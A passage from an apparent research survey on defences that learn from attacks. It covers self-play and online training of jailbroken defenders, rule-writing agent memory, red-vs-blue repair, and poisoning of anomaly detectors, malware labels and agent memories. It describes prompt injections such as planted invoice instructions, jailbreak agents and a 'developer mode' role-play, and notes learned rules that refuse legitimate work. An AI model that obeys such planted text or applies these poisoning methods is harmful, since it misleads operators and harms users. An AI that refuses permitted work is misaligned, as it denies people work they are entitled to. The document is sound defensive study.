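| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

Every attack success rate fell, so the defenders had learned more than how to beat the attacker they trained against. X-Teaming still succeeded at least 62% of the time. The training attacker wrote only single messages, which may explain why the defenders remained so vulnerable to attacks carried out over a conversation.

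Here too, both attackers and defenders overfit when they trained against fixed opponents. A defender trained only on a fixed set of attacks soon resisted nearly all of them but did worse on unfamiliar ones. On one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, attacks on the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 74% of the time before training, 51% after training on fixed attacks and 37% after self-play. On another benchmark, the two kinds of training did equally well. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used no tactic in more than 30%. This agrees with what OpenAI saw in its attacker-only runs, for which it gave no figures.

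The strength of the attacker used in training also matters. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter defender became more robust when it trained with a 14-billion-parameter attacker than with one of its own size. This result is consistent with OpenAI's decision to build its attacker from its best model. It also suggests that a defender's robustness may depend on how strong its training attacker is compared with the attackers it faces later.

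### Updating a defender while it works

All these defenders learn before release. *CLaaS*, or "continual learning as a service" (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), updates one while it is working. The defender, Qwen3-8B, keeps its original weights fixed, and the updates change only an adapter, a small set of extra weights.

The defender works through 100 scenarios. In each one, its instructions contain several rules, and another language model has up to three messages to make it break one. A program checks each reply against the rules. The attacker sees the reply and whether it broke a rule, then adjusts its next message, but its weights never change. This feedback makes the attacker much more effective. Before any updates, the defender kept to its rules in 54.3% of scenarios when the attacker had one message, 27.2% when it had three and 16.1% when it had five.

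The system stores each exchange, trains the adapter on batches of stored exchanges in the background, and loads the new version into the working defender. Each scenario occurs only once, since a deployed agent can't go back and try a different reply.

Fallah and colleagues compared three algorithms for training the defender. PPO and REINFORCE++ use only whether a reply passed, while SDPO also uses the checker's comments. In SDPO, a slowly changing copy of the model receives the comments, and the defender learns to match what that copy would have said. They also tested a version that left the weights unchanged and added a record of earlier attacks to the defender's instructions. The table shows how often the defender followed its rules in each version.

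| Method | Scenarios not yet met | All 100 scenarios, after training | Average loss on earlier scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | – | 27.2% | – |
| Record of past attacks | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 points |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 points |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

The defender had already trained on all 100 scenarios when it reached 75.2%, so the 61.2% is a better guide to how it handles new ones. That figure is the average score of copies saved after 20, 40, 60 and 80 scenarios, each tested on the remaining scenarios. Fallah and colleagues report that SDPO's gains on these were already large after the first 20 scenarios, which contain at most 60 attacking messages. The defender therefore improved roughly as fast as Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks, although those concentrated on one scenario at a time.

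Training can also collapse. With REINFORCE++, the final score rose from 31.2% to 43.9% when the system kept exchanges for up to 25 updates instead of one, but training collapsed when it kept them for 50. With SDPO, training did not collapse at 50. Old malware samples remain useful for training detectors because they are still valid examples of malware, but a stored exchange also contains the defender's own reply, which becomes a less reliable guide to improving the defender's behaviour as the defender changes. Too high a learning rate could also cause collapse within the first 20 to 40 scenarios, so an operator would have to find safe settings before deploying the defender.

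Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of the same kind and report no tests of general skills, so we don't know whether the defender kept its other abilities. They also report no tests against a different attacker, so it is unclear whether the defender learned to resist attacks in general or only this attacker's style. The checker scores only whether replies follow the rules, so a defender might gain points by giving safe but less helpful replies.

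The method also relies on a program that can immediately check whether each attack succeeded. Such a program is easy to write when the rules are explicit, as they are here. But a firm may not find out for months that its agent forwarded a confidential file, and in the meantime the system could store the exchange as a success for the agent and train on it.

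## Language-model agents that learn security rules from their own failures

In September 2026, Le and colleagues published Self-Evolving Defense (SED), a rule-writing system. Unlike Fallah and colleagues' defender, SED can learn from an attack without training an adapter, and it doesn't need a program that can check every reply at once.

### From a failure to a rule

SED handles each task as an episode with six steps:

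1. The system compares the user's request with the text of every stored rule and retrieves up to three, at most two of them from the same family of related rules. It also adds the nearest general rule above each one.
2. The agent reads these rules as part of its instructions and carries out the task.
3. A judge, which is the same model as the agent but called separately, reads the full record of the task.
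4. If the judge finds no harm, or the agent refused, the system stores nothing. If the judge finds harm, the system saves a record with a diagnosis of what went wrong.
5. The model turns that record into as many as three rules.
6. The system files each new rule in a tree that has general rules above specific ones.

The memory never changes in the middle of an episode, so a new rule can help only from the next task onwards.

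Suppose the two-server firm gives such an assistant access to its email and payment systems. A clerk asks it to process the month's invoices. One invoice contains a planted instruction to change the supplier's bank details, and the assistant follows it. The judge marks the episode as harmful, and SED writes a rule: when processing invoices, ignore any instruction inside an invoice to change bank details, and tell the clerk about it. The tree is empty, so this rule starts its first branch.

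A week later, a note in a shared spreadsheet gets the assistant to redirect an employee's salary. SED writes a second rule, finds that its name resembles the first rule's, and groups the two under a new general rule: never change payment details because of instructions in a document. If the next attack arrives in a calendar entry and concerns the firm's tax refund, only the general rule applies. A rule learned from another fake invoice would add nothing new, so SED would merge it into the first. A new rule broader than an existing one would go above it.

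The rules help only if the agent retrieves them. If the clerk asks only for a summary of the week's email, the request has little in common with rules about payments, so the assistant may open a fake invoice without reading those rules first. Le and colleagues list such misses among the reasons some attacks still succeed. In other cases, the agent had a relevant rule and did harm anyway. One agent declined to write a database query for stealing passwords, then wrote one to illustrate the syntax.

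### Results against adaptive attackers

Le and colleagues tested SED on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, using X-Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack agent that develops its own jailbreak strategies. Both attackers revise their messages based on the defended agent's replies, and both have a fixed number of queries for each request. The table gives attack success rates on the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with one part of the memory added in each row. RedCode, in the last column, is a fixed test of whether a coding agent will run risky code.

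| Memory | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming | RedCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 50.0% | 95.6% |
| Raw records of past failures | 42.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Plus rules written from the records | 28.1% | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Plus the tree (full SED) | 17.8% | 7.8% | 11.3% |

Raw records alone account for about 70% of the reduction in success rate for both adaptive attacks. Writing rules and arranging them in a tree then cuts the remaining success rate by more than half. Abstraction helps because one rule can cover many attacks. At one point in a HarmBench run, SED held 12 rules from 17 harmful episodes and had retrieved one rule 303 times. That rule covers requests to role-play an unrestricted "developer mode".

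A second check by the same model does not by itself account for the gains. GuardAgent, a defence that used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to check each proposed action against a fixed specification, still let through 87.8% of AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks and 47.4% of X-Teaming's.

SED also made successful attacks take more tries. In a stream of 100 requests, AutoDAN-Turbo broke the undefended agent on 98, with a median of 3 tries, and the agent with SED on 10, with a median of 11.5. Several of those 10 came at the start, when the memory was empty. An operator can avoid starting with an empty memory by loading rules drawn from other attacks. Even then, SED is close to a fixed defence until an attack succeeds, because it stores no episode when the agent refuses, while the attacker learns from each failed attempt.

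SED's lead was usually smaller on stronger models. The next-best defence was SafeHarbor, which retrieves safety rules from a memory that doesn't grow. SED beat it by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points in three of four comparisons on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In the fourth, AutoDAN-Turbo against GLM-5.2, the difference was 16 points.

SED's most striking result was on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions. Attack success on DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 49.0% to 0.42%, and the share of tasks the agent completed under attack rose from 44.4% to 87.9%. These figures may overstate what a firm could expect. Noor and Jiang (2026) point out in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* that the released code for this test uses the benchmark's own checker to decide which episodes enter memory. A deployed agent would have to rely on the judge, which can be wrong.

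### Frozen and evolving memory

Le and colleagues tested how much SED's protection depends on continued learning by running X-Teaming against GLM-5.2 on a single stream of HarmBench requests. Over the whole stream, attacks succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% when SED's memory was frozen after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when SED kept learning.

The frozen memory provided 10 of the 14 points of improvement. The other 4 points understate the benefit of continued learning, because they are averaged over the whole stream, including the first 100 requests, when freezing could make no difference.

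The attacker used the same method throughout, so rules learned from some requests helped with others. The test can't show how quickly a frozen memory would go out of date if attackers changed their methods, which is when continued learning should matter most.

### Can a memory overfit?

SED starts each benchmark with an empty memory, so most of its scores come from streams in which later attacks resemble earlier ones, with no held-out set H of unfamiliar attackers. Le and colleagues did not test rules learned against AutoDAN-Turbo on X-Teaming, or the reverse, though they could have. They acknowledge that SED may be less effective against attacks that differ substantially from past failures, because the stored rules may not cover them or the system may not retrieve the relevant rules.

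Repetition among the attacks could play a part. The sample injections from AgentDojo and from AgentDyn, a similar benchmark, begin in almost the same way, with a supposedly important message from a user who has the same name in both. A rule that recognised this opening would stop many such attacks, but an attacker could avoid it by changing the opening. To prevent such shallow matching, SED instructs the agent to treat signs such as role-play or urgency as supporting evidence, and to apply a rule only if the request also contains the harmful content that the rule describes. The general rules in the tree should also help, but a test with a different attacker is still needed.

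*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called HARD on attacks kept separate from the ones it learned from. HARD leaves the model fixed and rewrites the software around it, which controls what the model reads and which of its proposed actions go ahead. On the held-out attacks, indirect prompt injection succeeded 1.0% of the time and three other kinds of attack succeeded between 6.7% and 15.4% of the time, compared with 13% to 66% for hand-written defences. The held-out attacks were of the same four kinds as the training attacks, so this is evidence of transfer to new cases of a known threat. HARD also did better than the hand-written defences against two attackers that adjusted to the agent's responses.

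### Rules that block legitimate work

In the firm's example, the general rule forbids changing payment details based on instructions in a document. If SED had produced the rule "never change payment details", the assistant would also refuse a payroll manager who needs to update an employee's account.

Le and colleagues measured how SED's learned rules affect performance on legitimate tasks, using AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with legitimate ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 66.9% on the legitimate tasks with no memory and 64.7% with a frozen library of 14 rules that SED had learned from the harmful tasks, a loss of 2.2 points. The share of legitimate tasks it refused rose from zero to 5.1%. In a separate comparison, SED kept learning during the legitimate tasks, and the agent scored 63.1%, 4.2 points below the undefended agent's 67.3%.

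Le and colleagues attribute the extra loss to the judge. Some tasks have a lawful goal but include a step that looks criminal, such as paying an investigator through a hidden site on the Tor network. The judge marked these as harmful, SED wrote rules against them, and the rules then blocked similar legitimate tasks.

Little in the loop would correct such a rule. A harmful episode can lead SED to add rules, but once a rule makes the agent refuse a type of task, SED can no longer see such tasks end harmlessly and learn that the rule was too strict. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a 2026 survey, warns more generally that updating a guard can change the evidence that governs later updates.

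Noor and Jiang saw similar errors in controlled tests with no attacker. The judge sometimes flagged the agent for adding a colleague or summarising a restricted channel for someone with permission to read it. They didn't measure how often this happened.

They also tried two ways of narrowing rules in a setting where an attacker had deliberately provoked an overly broad one. The first shows the model a matching legitimate case alongside the harmful one when it writes the rule. The second generates eight legitimate requests, checks whether the new rule is too broad or would block them, and has the model rewrite it if so. With Nvidia's Nemotron as the agent, success on the affected legitimate tasks rose from 52% to 82% with the first method and 88% with the second. With gpt-oss-120b, it rose from 44% to 72% with the first and 60% with the second, so the better method differed between the two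 models. Even when a rule contained the right exception, the agent sometimes refused a legitimate request because it looked like the attack.

A rule can also be wrong because it rests on too little evidence. SED can write one after a single failure. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, let a guard model use a broad rule only after the rule has built up a record. If s cases support the rule and c contradict it, its trust score is a cautious estimate of its accuracy:

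trust = the δ-quantile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution,

where δ is the accepted chance that the true accuracy is lower. For a rule with no contradictions, this simplifies to δ^(1/(s + 1)). With δ set at 5%, one supporting case gives a trust score of 0.22, and 20 give 0.87, although the rule has been right every time in both cases.

LiSA learns from user reports of wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals. When similar cases have had opposite answers, it adds narrower rules. For instance, colleagues may share information for routine coordination, but they may share a client's insurance details only if the recipient clearly needs them.

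Kim and colleagues simulated the reports and tested the guard on cases it had not learned from. The guard's F1 score was 0.818 without adaptation, 0.936 with a method that stores only broad rules, and 0.962 with LiSA. When 20% of the reports were wrong, the score fell to 0.857 with broad rules alone and 0.917 with LiSA. Without the trust scores, LiSA's score fell to 0.854. Waiting for evidence therefore made adaptation more stable, but a new attack could succeed several times before a rule against it took effect.

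A rule library can stop growing. In *AIR* (2026), three kinds of agent went through three rounds of risky tasks and ended with 9, 11 and 6 rules, none of them added after the second round. But the risks stayed the same in every round. If a firm's attackers and legitimate work both kept changing, the system would keep needing new rules.

### Repairing the target instead of instructing the agent

Another way to learn from failures is to fix the system that the attacker broke into. In *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a red agent repeatedly attacks a program and a blue agent repairs it. Neither agent's weights change, and both start afresh each round, so only the repairs carry over.

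The target was a pharmacy management application with ten selected vulnerabilities. In each round, the red agent probed the application and reported what it had broken and how. The blue agent used the report to find the fault, edit the code and restart the service. Both agents used Gemini 3.0 Flash. A defence counted as successful only if the attack failed and the application still worked.

The success rate reached 80% in the third round and 90% in the fifth. No repair broke the service. In a comparison system whose agents cooperated without an attacker, the attack failed in up to 60% of cases because the service no longer worked. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the red agent's reports, which specified exactly what the blue agent had to fix. The test covered only ten flaws in one application, so each flaw changes the success rate by 10 percentage points, and the rates could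 easily differ elsewhere.

Code repair avoids part of the trade-off in the two-server game, because fixing a flaw on the file server takes no protection away from the payroll server. The repair also works against every attacker who relies on that flaw. It can still be too narrow if it blocks one exploit but leaves the underlying fault. The experiment didn't test the finished code against a different attack agent.

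Huang and colleagues used the same loop to improve the written rules of a guard in front of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an older model they chose for its weak built-in safety. The attacker could make up to 30 attempts per harmful request. At first it succeeded on every request, in 1.5 attempts on average. By the fourth round, the guard stopped 45% of the requests, and the attacker needed about 11 attempts to succeed on the rest. The attacker responded to the current guard in each round, so the 45% measures more than success against old attacks.

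Two further tests checked for forgetting and overfitting. Later versions of the guard did better than earlier ones against attacks from every previous round, so adding rules did not cause forgetting. The final guard also did better than the original on prewritten prompts from four other benchmarks, though there was sometimes little room to improve. On one benchmark, the original guard already blocked 96% of the prompts, even though it had stopped none of the adaptive attacks, and the final guard blocked 99%.

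The guard seldom blocked harmless prompts, but the reported rate comes from the same kind of generated examples that the system used to check its new rules. The guard might make more mistakes on real users' requests.

### Memory compared with weights

Operators can reverse a memory update by deleting a rule. To undo a weight update, they usually have to restore an earlier copy of the model, which also removes everything else the model has learned since. They can remove an adapter like Fallah and colleagues' to restore the original model, but they have no simple way to remove one lesson from the adapter.

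A mistaken rule is harder to remove fully from a tree. When SED groups the invoice and salary rules, it writes a general rule that draws on both. If the salary rule later proves wrong, deleting it leaves the general rule in place. Kim and colleagues rebuild the rule set from all the reports so far at each update, because adding rules one by one leaves overlapping rules and makes the result depend on the order of the reports. With either method, an operator can undo a bad update by restoring a saved copy of the memory.

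Rules are also easier to inspect than a network's weights. A manager who reads "never change payment details" can see the problem before any payroll request fails, whereas the same mistake in the weights would show up only in tests or complaints. The format of the rules can make review easier still. Each rule in *AgentGuard* (2026), a system for coding agents, states when it applies, what not to do, any exceptions and what to do instead, and links to the evidence behind it. The memory-update instructions in *SafeCoEvo* (2026) favor lessons that apply under narrow conditions over rules that are stricter everywhere. But reading a rule doesn't show how the model will apply it, as Noor and Jiang's mistaken refusals show, so an operator still has to test the agent on legitimate tasks after each update.

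Memory updates also take little computation. On a benchmark of coding tasks, SED judged 96 of 1,424 episodes harmful and condensed them into 23 rules. The agent used fewer tokens per task than it did without SED, because it refused harmful tasks early instead of completing them. Ruan and colleagues add that retraining requires access to the model's parameters, which a firm that rents a model may not have.

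Memory's main disadvantage is that it helps only if the model makes good use of what it reads. Fallah and colleagues' defender did not benefit from a record of past attacks, although weight updates helped it considerably. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raw records alone more than halved the success of both adaptive attacks. The models, attacks and forms of memory all differed, so the results don't isolate the cause. But they suggest that operators should test whether their model benefits from stored lessons before relying on them instead of retraining.

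## Demonstrated attacks on the learning process

An agent that learns from its opponent lets the opponent choose part of its training data. The attacker in the three-route game did this on a small scale by faking a habit of sending email attacks. Poisoning goes further by making the agent's own updates harm it.

Early demonstrations targeted anomaly detectors, which model normal activity and raise an alarm when something departs from it. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector for backbone networks, the high-capacity links that carry much of the internet's traffic. An attacker who adds traffic while such a detector is learning can distort its model of normal activity, so that it misses a later attack. The paper evaluated several of these poisoning techniques and developed a defence.

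### Dragging the centre

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much effort poisoning a simple detector takes. The detector represents each event, such as a web request, as a point. It accepts a new point if it lies within a fixed radius of the average of past points, then includes that point in the average. An attacker who wants it to accept a point outside this circle first sends harmless points just inside the edge nearest the target. Each one moves the circle slightly closer to the target.

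Suppose the attacker knows the detector's state and controls all incoming data. If the centre averages all the data ever seen, starting from n points, the k-th attack point is one of n + k and moves the centre by r/(n + k). After i attack points, the centre has moved at most

r × ln(1 + i/n).

With n = 1,000, moving one radius takes about 1,718 points and moving three takes about 19,086. The number of points needed grows exponentially with distance because each point reduces the influence of the next.

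Legitimate points lose influence too, so this detector gets slower at following legitimate change. A detector can keep up by holding the amount of data fixed and dropping an old point whenever a new one arrives. Each attack point then moves the centre by r/n, and moving it three radii takes only 3,000 points. The table compares the number of points an attack needs with the time the detector needs to follow a legitimate shift in traffic, assuming the shift is small enough for the detector to accept the new points. In the last two rows, each new point replaces an average old one.

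| What the detector keeps | Honest points needed to follow 90% of a shift | Attack points needed to move three radii |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, starting from 1,000 points | 9,000 | 19,086 |
| The equivalent of 1,000 points | about 2,300 | 3,000 |
| The equivalent of 100 points | about 230 | 300 |

Cutting the memory to a tenth makes the detector adapt ten times as fast, but it also lets an attacker poison it with a tenth as many points. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the stored point most similar to the new one, which keeps the data varied. The number of points the attack needed still grew only linearly, and on data with many features the attack progressed faster than it did against the simpler rule.

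Forgetting does help a detector recover after an attack. If the attacker moves the centre by one radius and then stops, a detector with full memory needs about 24,500 honest points to undo 90% of the damage, while one that keeps 1,000 points needs about 2,300. Both figures assume that the displaced detector still accepts honest traffic.

### Limiting the attacker's share

An attacker seldom controls all the traffic. Suppose it supplies a share ν of the points and the rest are honest, centred where the detector started. An attack point pushes the centre outwards by r/n, and an honest point pulls it back on average by d/n, where d is the distance it has already moved. The two effects balance when νr = (1 − ν)d, so the expected displacement never exceeds

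r × ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most about 0.05 radii, however long the attack lasts. Moving it one radius requires half the traffic, and moving it three radii requires 75%.

This ceiling doesn't depend on n. A detector with a shorter memory reaches it sooner, and its centre fluctuates more, but the expected damage stays the same. Limiting the attacker's share therefore slows adaptation less than keeping all past data does. An operator could limit that share by capping how much the detector learns from any one sender. The cap would also slow learning about a busy new customer, and an attacker with many addresses could get around it.

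The calculation assumes that the detector accepts all honest points. Once the centre has moved far enough, the detector may start to reject some of them, which weakens their pull on the centre back towards its original position. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that returns the detector to a saved safe state if it rejects more than a share α of honest traffic. With ν at 5% and α at 1%, the ceiling rises only slightly, to 0.06 radii. Their tests on recorded web requests and real exploits confirmed the bounds and suggested that the protections were practical.

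Rollback also discards what the detector learned from honest traffic. To measure α, the operator needs traffic known to be honest. If legitimate traffic has changed permanently, the safe state is out of date, and the detector will reject the new traffic again.

### Poisoning malware detectors through their labels

Malware detectors that retrain on new samples often take their labels from antivirus products. These products often look for specific patterns in a file, while learned detectors weigh many features. A small edit can therefore reverse the antivirus verdict while barely changing the features the detector uses. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploited this difference in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*. After retraining on enough of these mislabelled files, the detector also misclassifies the original, unedited program.

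The attacker could submit files to a labelling service and see the verdicts, but knew nothing about the detectors. The researchers chose 60 target programs, half malware and half harmless, and used 13 antivirus products to label their poisoned files. They then trained eight types of detector on data that included these files. With five poisoned files per target, or 0.22% of the training data in total, the detectors misclassified 56% of the targets on average. With 100 per target, or 3.7% in total, they misclassified 92%. The study's headline figure of 0.06% is the share of the training data poisoned for a single target.

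In Kloft and Laskov's model, poisoning 3.7% of the data would move the centre by less than 0.04 radii. Their guarantee doesn't apply to these detectors, which can learn an exception for one program without changing much else. That also makes the poisoning hard to notice. The detectors' average F1 score on clean test files fell only from 97.43% to 97.37%, so testing on a trusted reference set would reveal little unless the set contained the targets.

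With any one of six published defences in place, the detectors still misclassified between 82% and 87% of the targets. Five of the defences filter the training data, and in this test each removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The sixth, a form of robust averaging, trains five models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions. The filters remove samples that stand out, but the attacker's samples resemble ordinary files. Combining models probably failed because 100 variants of each target, split five ways, still leave about 20 in each model's training data. Filtering can also hinder adaptation, since the first examples of a new malware family may look suspicious too.

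Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend recording where each file came from, limiting near-duplicates, and running extra checks on files whose labels change suddenly, but they didn't test these measures. Their experiment assumes that the victim collects the attacker's files, though checking where files come from might prevent that. A waiting period like the one in SEED would help only if the antivirus products corrected their verdicts in the meantime.

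Correct labels don't rule out poisoning either. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested an attacker who added correctly labelled harmless programs containing a hidden pattern, so that the retrained classifier would associate the pattern with safety and pass malware that carried it. The attacker knew a tenth of the original training data. In the strongest setting, poisoning added nothing, because all malware carrying the pattern passed both before poisoning and after 100 poisoned files were added. With a weaker pattern, 1,000 poisoned files raised the attack's success rate from 78% to 86%.

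To succeed fully, the malware also had to avoid a drift detector, which sends the most unusual files to an analyst. Adding more poison sometimes made this harder. One type of drift detector compresses each file into a short description and has to keep the descriptions of different files distinct. When many poisoned files crowded the region for harmless software, this detector moved some of them outwards, where they looked unusual. This protection isn't dependable, because on one of the two data sets a larger version of the detector moved them closer to the harmless region instead. The experiment also favoured the attacker by adding no new unpoisoned files during retraining.

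Human review also takes time. In most of the tests the analyst inspected 500 files, about 8% of a month's samples in the Windows data. Reviewing 500 would take more than six days at the rate of 80 a day that Pendlebury and colleagues cite.

Detectors that label their own training data have no analyst to slow an attacker down, and *ADAPT* describes defending them against targeted poisoning as an open problem. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that storing old samples to keep a detector from forgetting can also preserve poisoned ones.

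### Poisoning an agent's memory

A single prompt injection can have a lasting effect on a language-model agent with persistent memory. If an email claims that the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address, the agent may save this as a preference and follow it long after reading the email. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how long such effects last in five memory systems. The agents, driven by GPT-5.6-Luna, worked through series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with each task in a separate session. The attacker added text to the result of one tool call, usually in the first session, and did nothing more.

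With a plain instruction, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. The researchers then had another model refine the instruction for each memory system through trial runs. The table shows how the refined instructions did in two tests. In the first, all the tasks were of one kind. The second was harder and mixed all four kinds after about 50 harmless conversations had filled the memory.

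| Memory system | One kind of task: later tasks affected | One kind of task: runs affected at least once | Filled memory: later tasks affected | Filled memory: runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 71.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 30.1% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 50.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 39.8% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 66.7% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

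Harmless memories protected the agents mostly by competing with poisoned ones for retrieval, much as normal data points pull an anomaly detector's centre back, but one poisoned tool result still affected 45% of the runs with Memora at least once. Without the earlier conversations, some effects lasted more than 30 sessions. The effects weakened over time in four of the systems, but continued to appear in about 15% of tasks with Letta, which keeps some memories always in context.

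The poisoned instructions could also spread. When an agent obeyed one, the memory system could record that action as a new memory, which then looked like an established practice. With refined instructions, between 37% and 63% of the poisoned retrievals included a memory created this way, so deleting the original entry would often not be enough. Restoring an earlier copy of the memory would remove both, but the operator would need provenance records to find the poisoned session. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test any defences.

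Attackers can also plant false memories about the user. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting false facts about users through documents, web pages and code repositories. GPT-5.5 stored these facts in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. When an assistant retrieved a false fact in a later conversation, it took the action the attacker wanted 60% to 89% of the time. That range excludes cases in which the assistant never retrieved the memory, so it isn't the success rate of the whole attack.

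Simple vetting stops some attacks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier demonstration because it required the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which removing duplicates would prevent. But selective storage is not enough by itself. The attack in *MemPoison* (2026) is designed to get past memory systems that save only selected information. SED's judge makes it more selective than most, but the attacker still supplies the episode that the judge reads.

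*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents perform better on long tasks when they store and retrieve memories eagerly, but that doing so gives attackers more openings. It also found that existing defences against prompt injection protect only partly against memory poisoning.

### Provoking an agent to block too much

An attacker may prefer to make a defender too strict. Suppose the attacker stages clumsy break-ins at the two-server firm and makes them appear to come from its main supplier. The defender learns to block the supplier, and the firm's deliveries stop even though no break-in succeeded.

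The labelling attack can also make malware detectors flag harmless programs. With the labels from all 13 products, the detectors wrongly flagged 87.5% of the harmless targets. Yang, Wang and colleagues also submitted 30 altered harmless programs to VirusTotal, a public service that combines the verdicts of more than 70 antivirus products. The average number of products that flagged each program rose from 0 to 25.9, well above the threshold of about 10 that researchers commonly use to label a file as malware. For 30 altered malware programs, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, still above that threshold, so the test did not show that an attacker could get malware labelled as harmless on the real service. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) had earlier used false labels to make Android detectors reject harmless apps.

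Noor and Jiang showed that an attacker can also push agents that write their own rules into over-blocking. Safeguards can be attacked too. *Online AutoML* (2026), which studies learning systems for networks of connected devices, warns that poisoned data can set off false drift alarms and make a system discard a good model too early. Kloft and Laskov's rollback rule could be open to similar abuse. An attacker who repeatedly pushed the false-alarm rate over the limit would keep returning the detector to its old state, preventing it from learning about legitimate changes.

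### How long to wait before learning

Most of these defences delay learning or discard some evidence. Delay can hurt performance even when nobody is poisoning the data. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested a jailbreak detector that retrained on its own labels as attacks changed. The detector did as well as one retrained on correct labels, but its performance declined as the time between updates grew. Self-labelling worked because the attacks changed slowly enough for the detector to keep recognising them between updates. A patient poisoner also makes small changes, so good results on natural drift don't show that such a detector would be safe from poisoning.

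Requiring repeated evidence before applying a rule makes false rules harder to plant, but it also delays the response to real attacks. If an operator using LiSA's trust score required 20 supporting cases before applying a broad rule, an attacker would have to stage 20 convincing incidents to plant one. The firm would also have to see 20 cases of a real new attack before the rule took effect. Automation makes incidents easy to stage, while each real attack may cause a breach, so a higher threshold can hurt the defender more than the attacker. Kim and colleagues tested the score with randomly wrong reports, which are easier to outweigh than reports coordinated by an attacker.

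The delay can depend on how much harm a mistake would do. The firm's defender could isolate a server for an hour after one alarm, because that response ends by itself, but wait for several independent reports before it blocks a supplier permanently. This limits how long a planted lesson can do harm, and it doesn't slow the first response. An attacker could still trigger the temporary response repeatedly, so the operator would also have to limit how often the defender can use it.

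## What has been observed in deployed systems

A security product advertised as "self-learning" may build a baseline of normal activity from the customer's own traffic and keep updating it. It may instead run a model that learns only when the vendor retrains it centrally and releases a new version, or it may be an agent that rewrites its own rules while it works. These practices differ in who can check a change before it takes effect. A vendor can test a new model before release, but nobody reviews each update to a baseline that changes every minute, and the updates differ from site to site.

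Kloft and Laskov's anomaly detector is a simple baseline for on-site updating, though they tested it on recorded web requests. Measuring what updating adds on a live network would require running a frozen copy of the detector beside the updating one and comparing both against confirmed intrusions. SED shows how an agent can rewrite its own rules, but Le and colleagues tested it on benchmarks, not in a working firm. OpenAI has described central retraining in some detail, most concretely for its browser agent, Atlas.

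Even well-known products may lack outside testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a review of the safety features of deployed AI agents, found no third-party testing and no agent-specific safety evaluation for Perplexity's Comet. Comet is a browser agent that works without asking for approval once a user has started it.

### Facebook's response cycle

Defences that adapt in operation are older than language-model agents. Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, describe the software that checked every action on Facebook for phishing, spam and fake accounts, about 25 billion actions a day. Its opponents were people with stolen accounts and networks of hijacked computers, who changed their methods when a filter stopped them. The paper divides the contest into four phases:

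1. Attack: the attack is under way and the defender hasn't noticed it.
2. Detect: the defender has noticed and is preparing a response, for instance by training a model.
3. Defense: the response works and the attacker hasn't noticed.
4. Mutate: the attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around the response.

The defender tries to shorten the Attack and Detect phases and lengthen Defense and Mutate. Facebook's engineers shortened Detect by letting new models, features and rules load without a restart. During busy periods, some models could receive new training data every second. Stein and colleagues were willing to give up accuracy for speed, preferring a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000.

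They advise lengthening Defense by hiding the response. Messages from a suspected phishing account stay visible to the sender but not to the intended victims, so the attacker can't rely on test messages to find out whether the filter has changed. A hidden response would also mislead automated attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues, which depend on scoring each attempt. Keeping only the mechanism secret is less effective, since Nasr and colleagues' search usually broke MELON without information about how that defence worked. Hiding the response also makes it harder for the defender to learn of its mistakes, because an honest user whose messages silently disappear has no reason to complain.

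To lengthen the Mutate phase, the defender should rely on features that are hard for the attacker to change. When Facebook filtered phishing messages by their wording, attackers inserted punctuation, formatting tags and images. When it filtered by the senders' network addresses, attackers had to route their attacks through hijacked computers and proxies around the world. Stein and colleagues warn against overfitting to superficial features that an attacker can easily alter, which this report calls opponent overfitting.

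The system also learned from users' spam reports, which attackers tried to manipulate. Facebook responded by tracking each reporter's reputation and limiting how often anyone could report. Stein and colleagues believe the system made the site safer, but they built it and give no before-and-after figures. Their paper is therefore better evidence of how attackers behaved than of how well the defence worked.

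### Hardening ChatGPT Atlas

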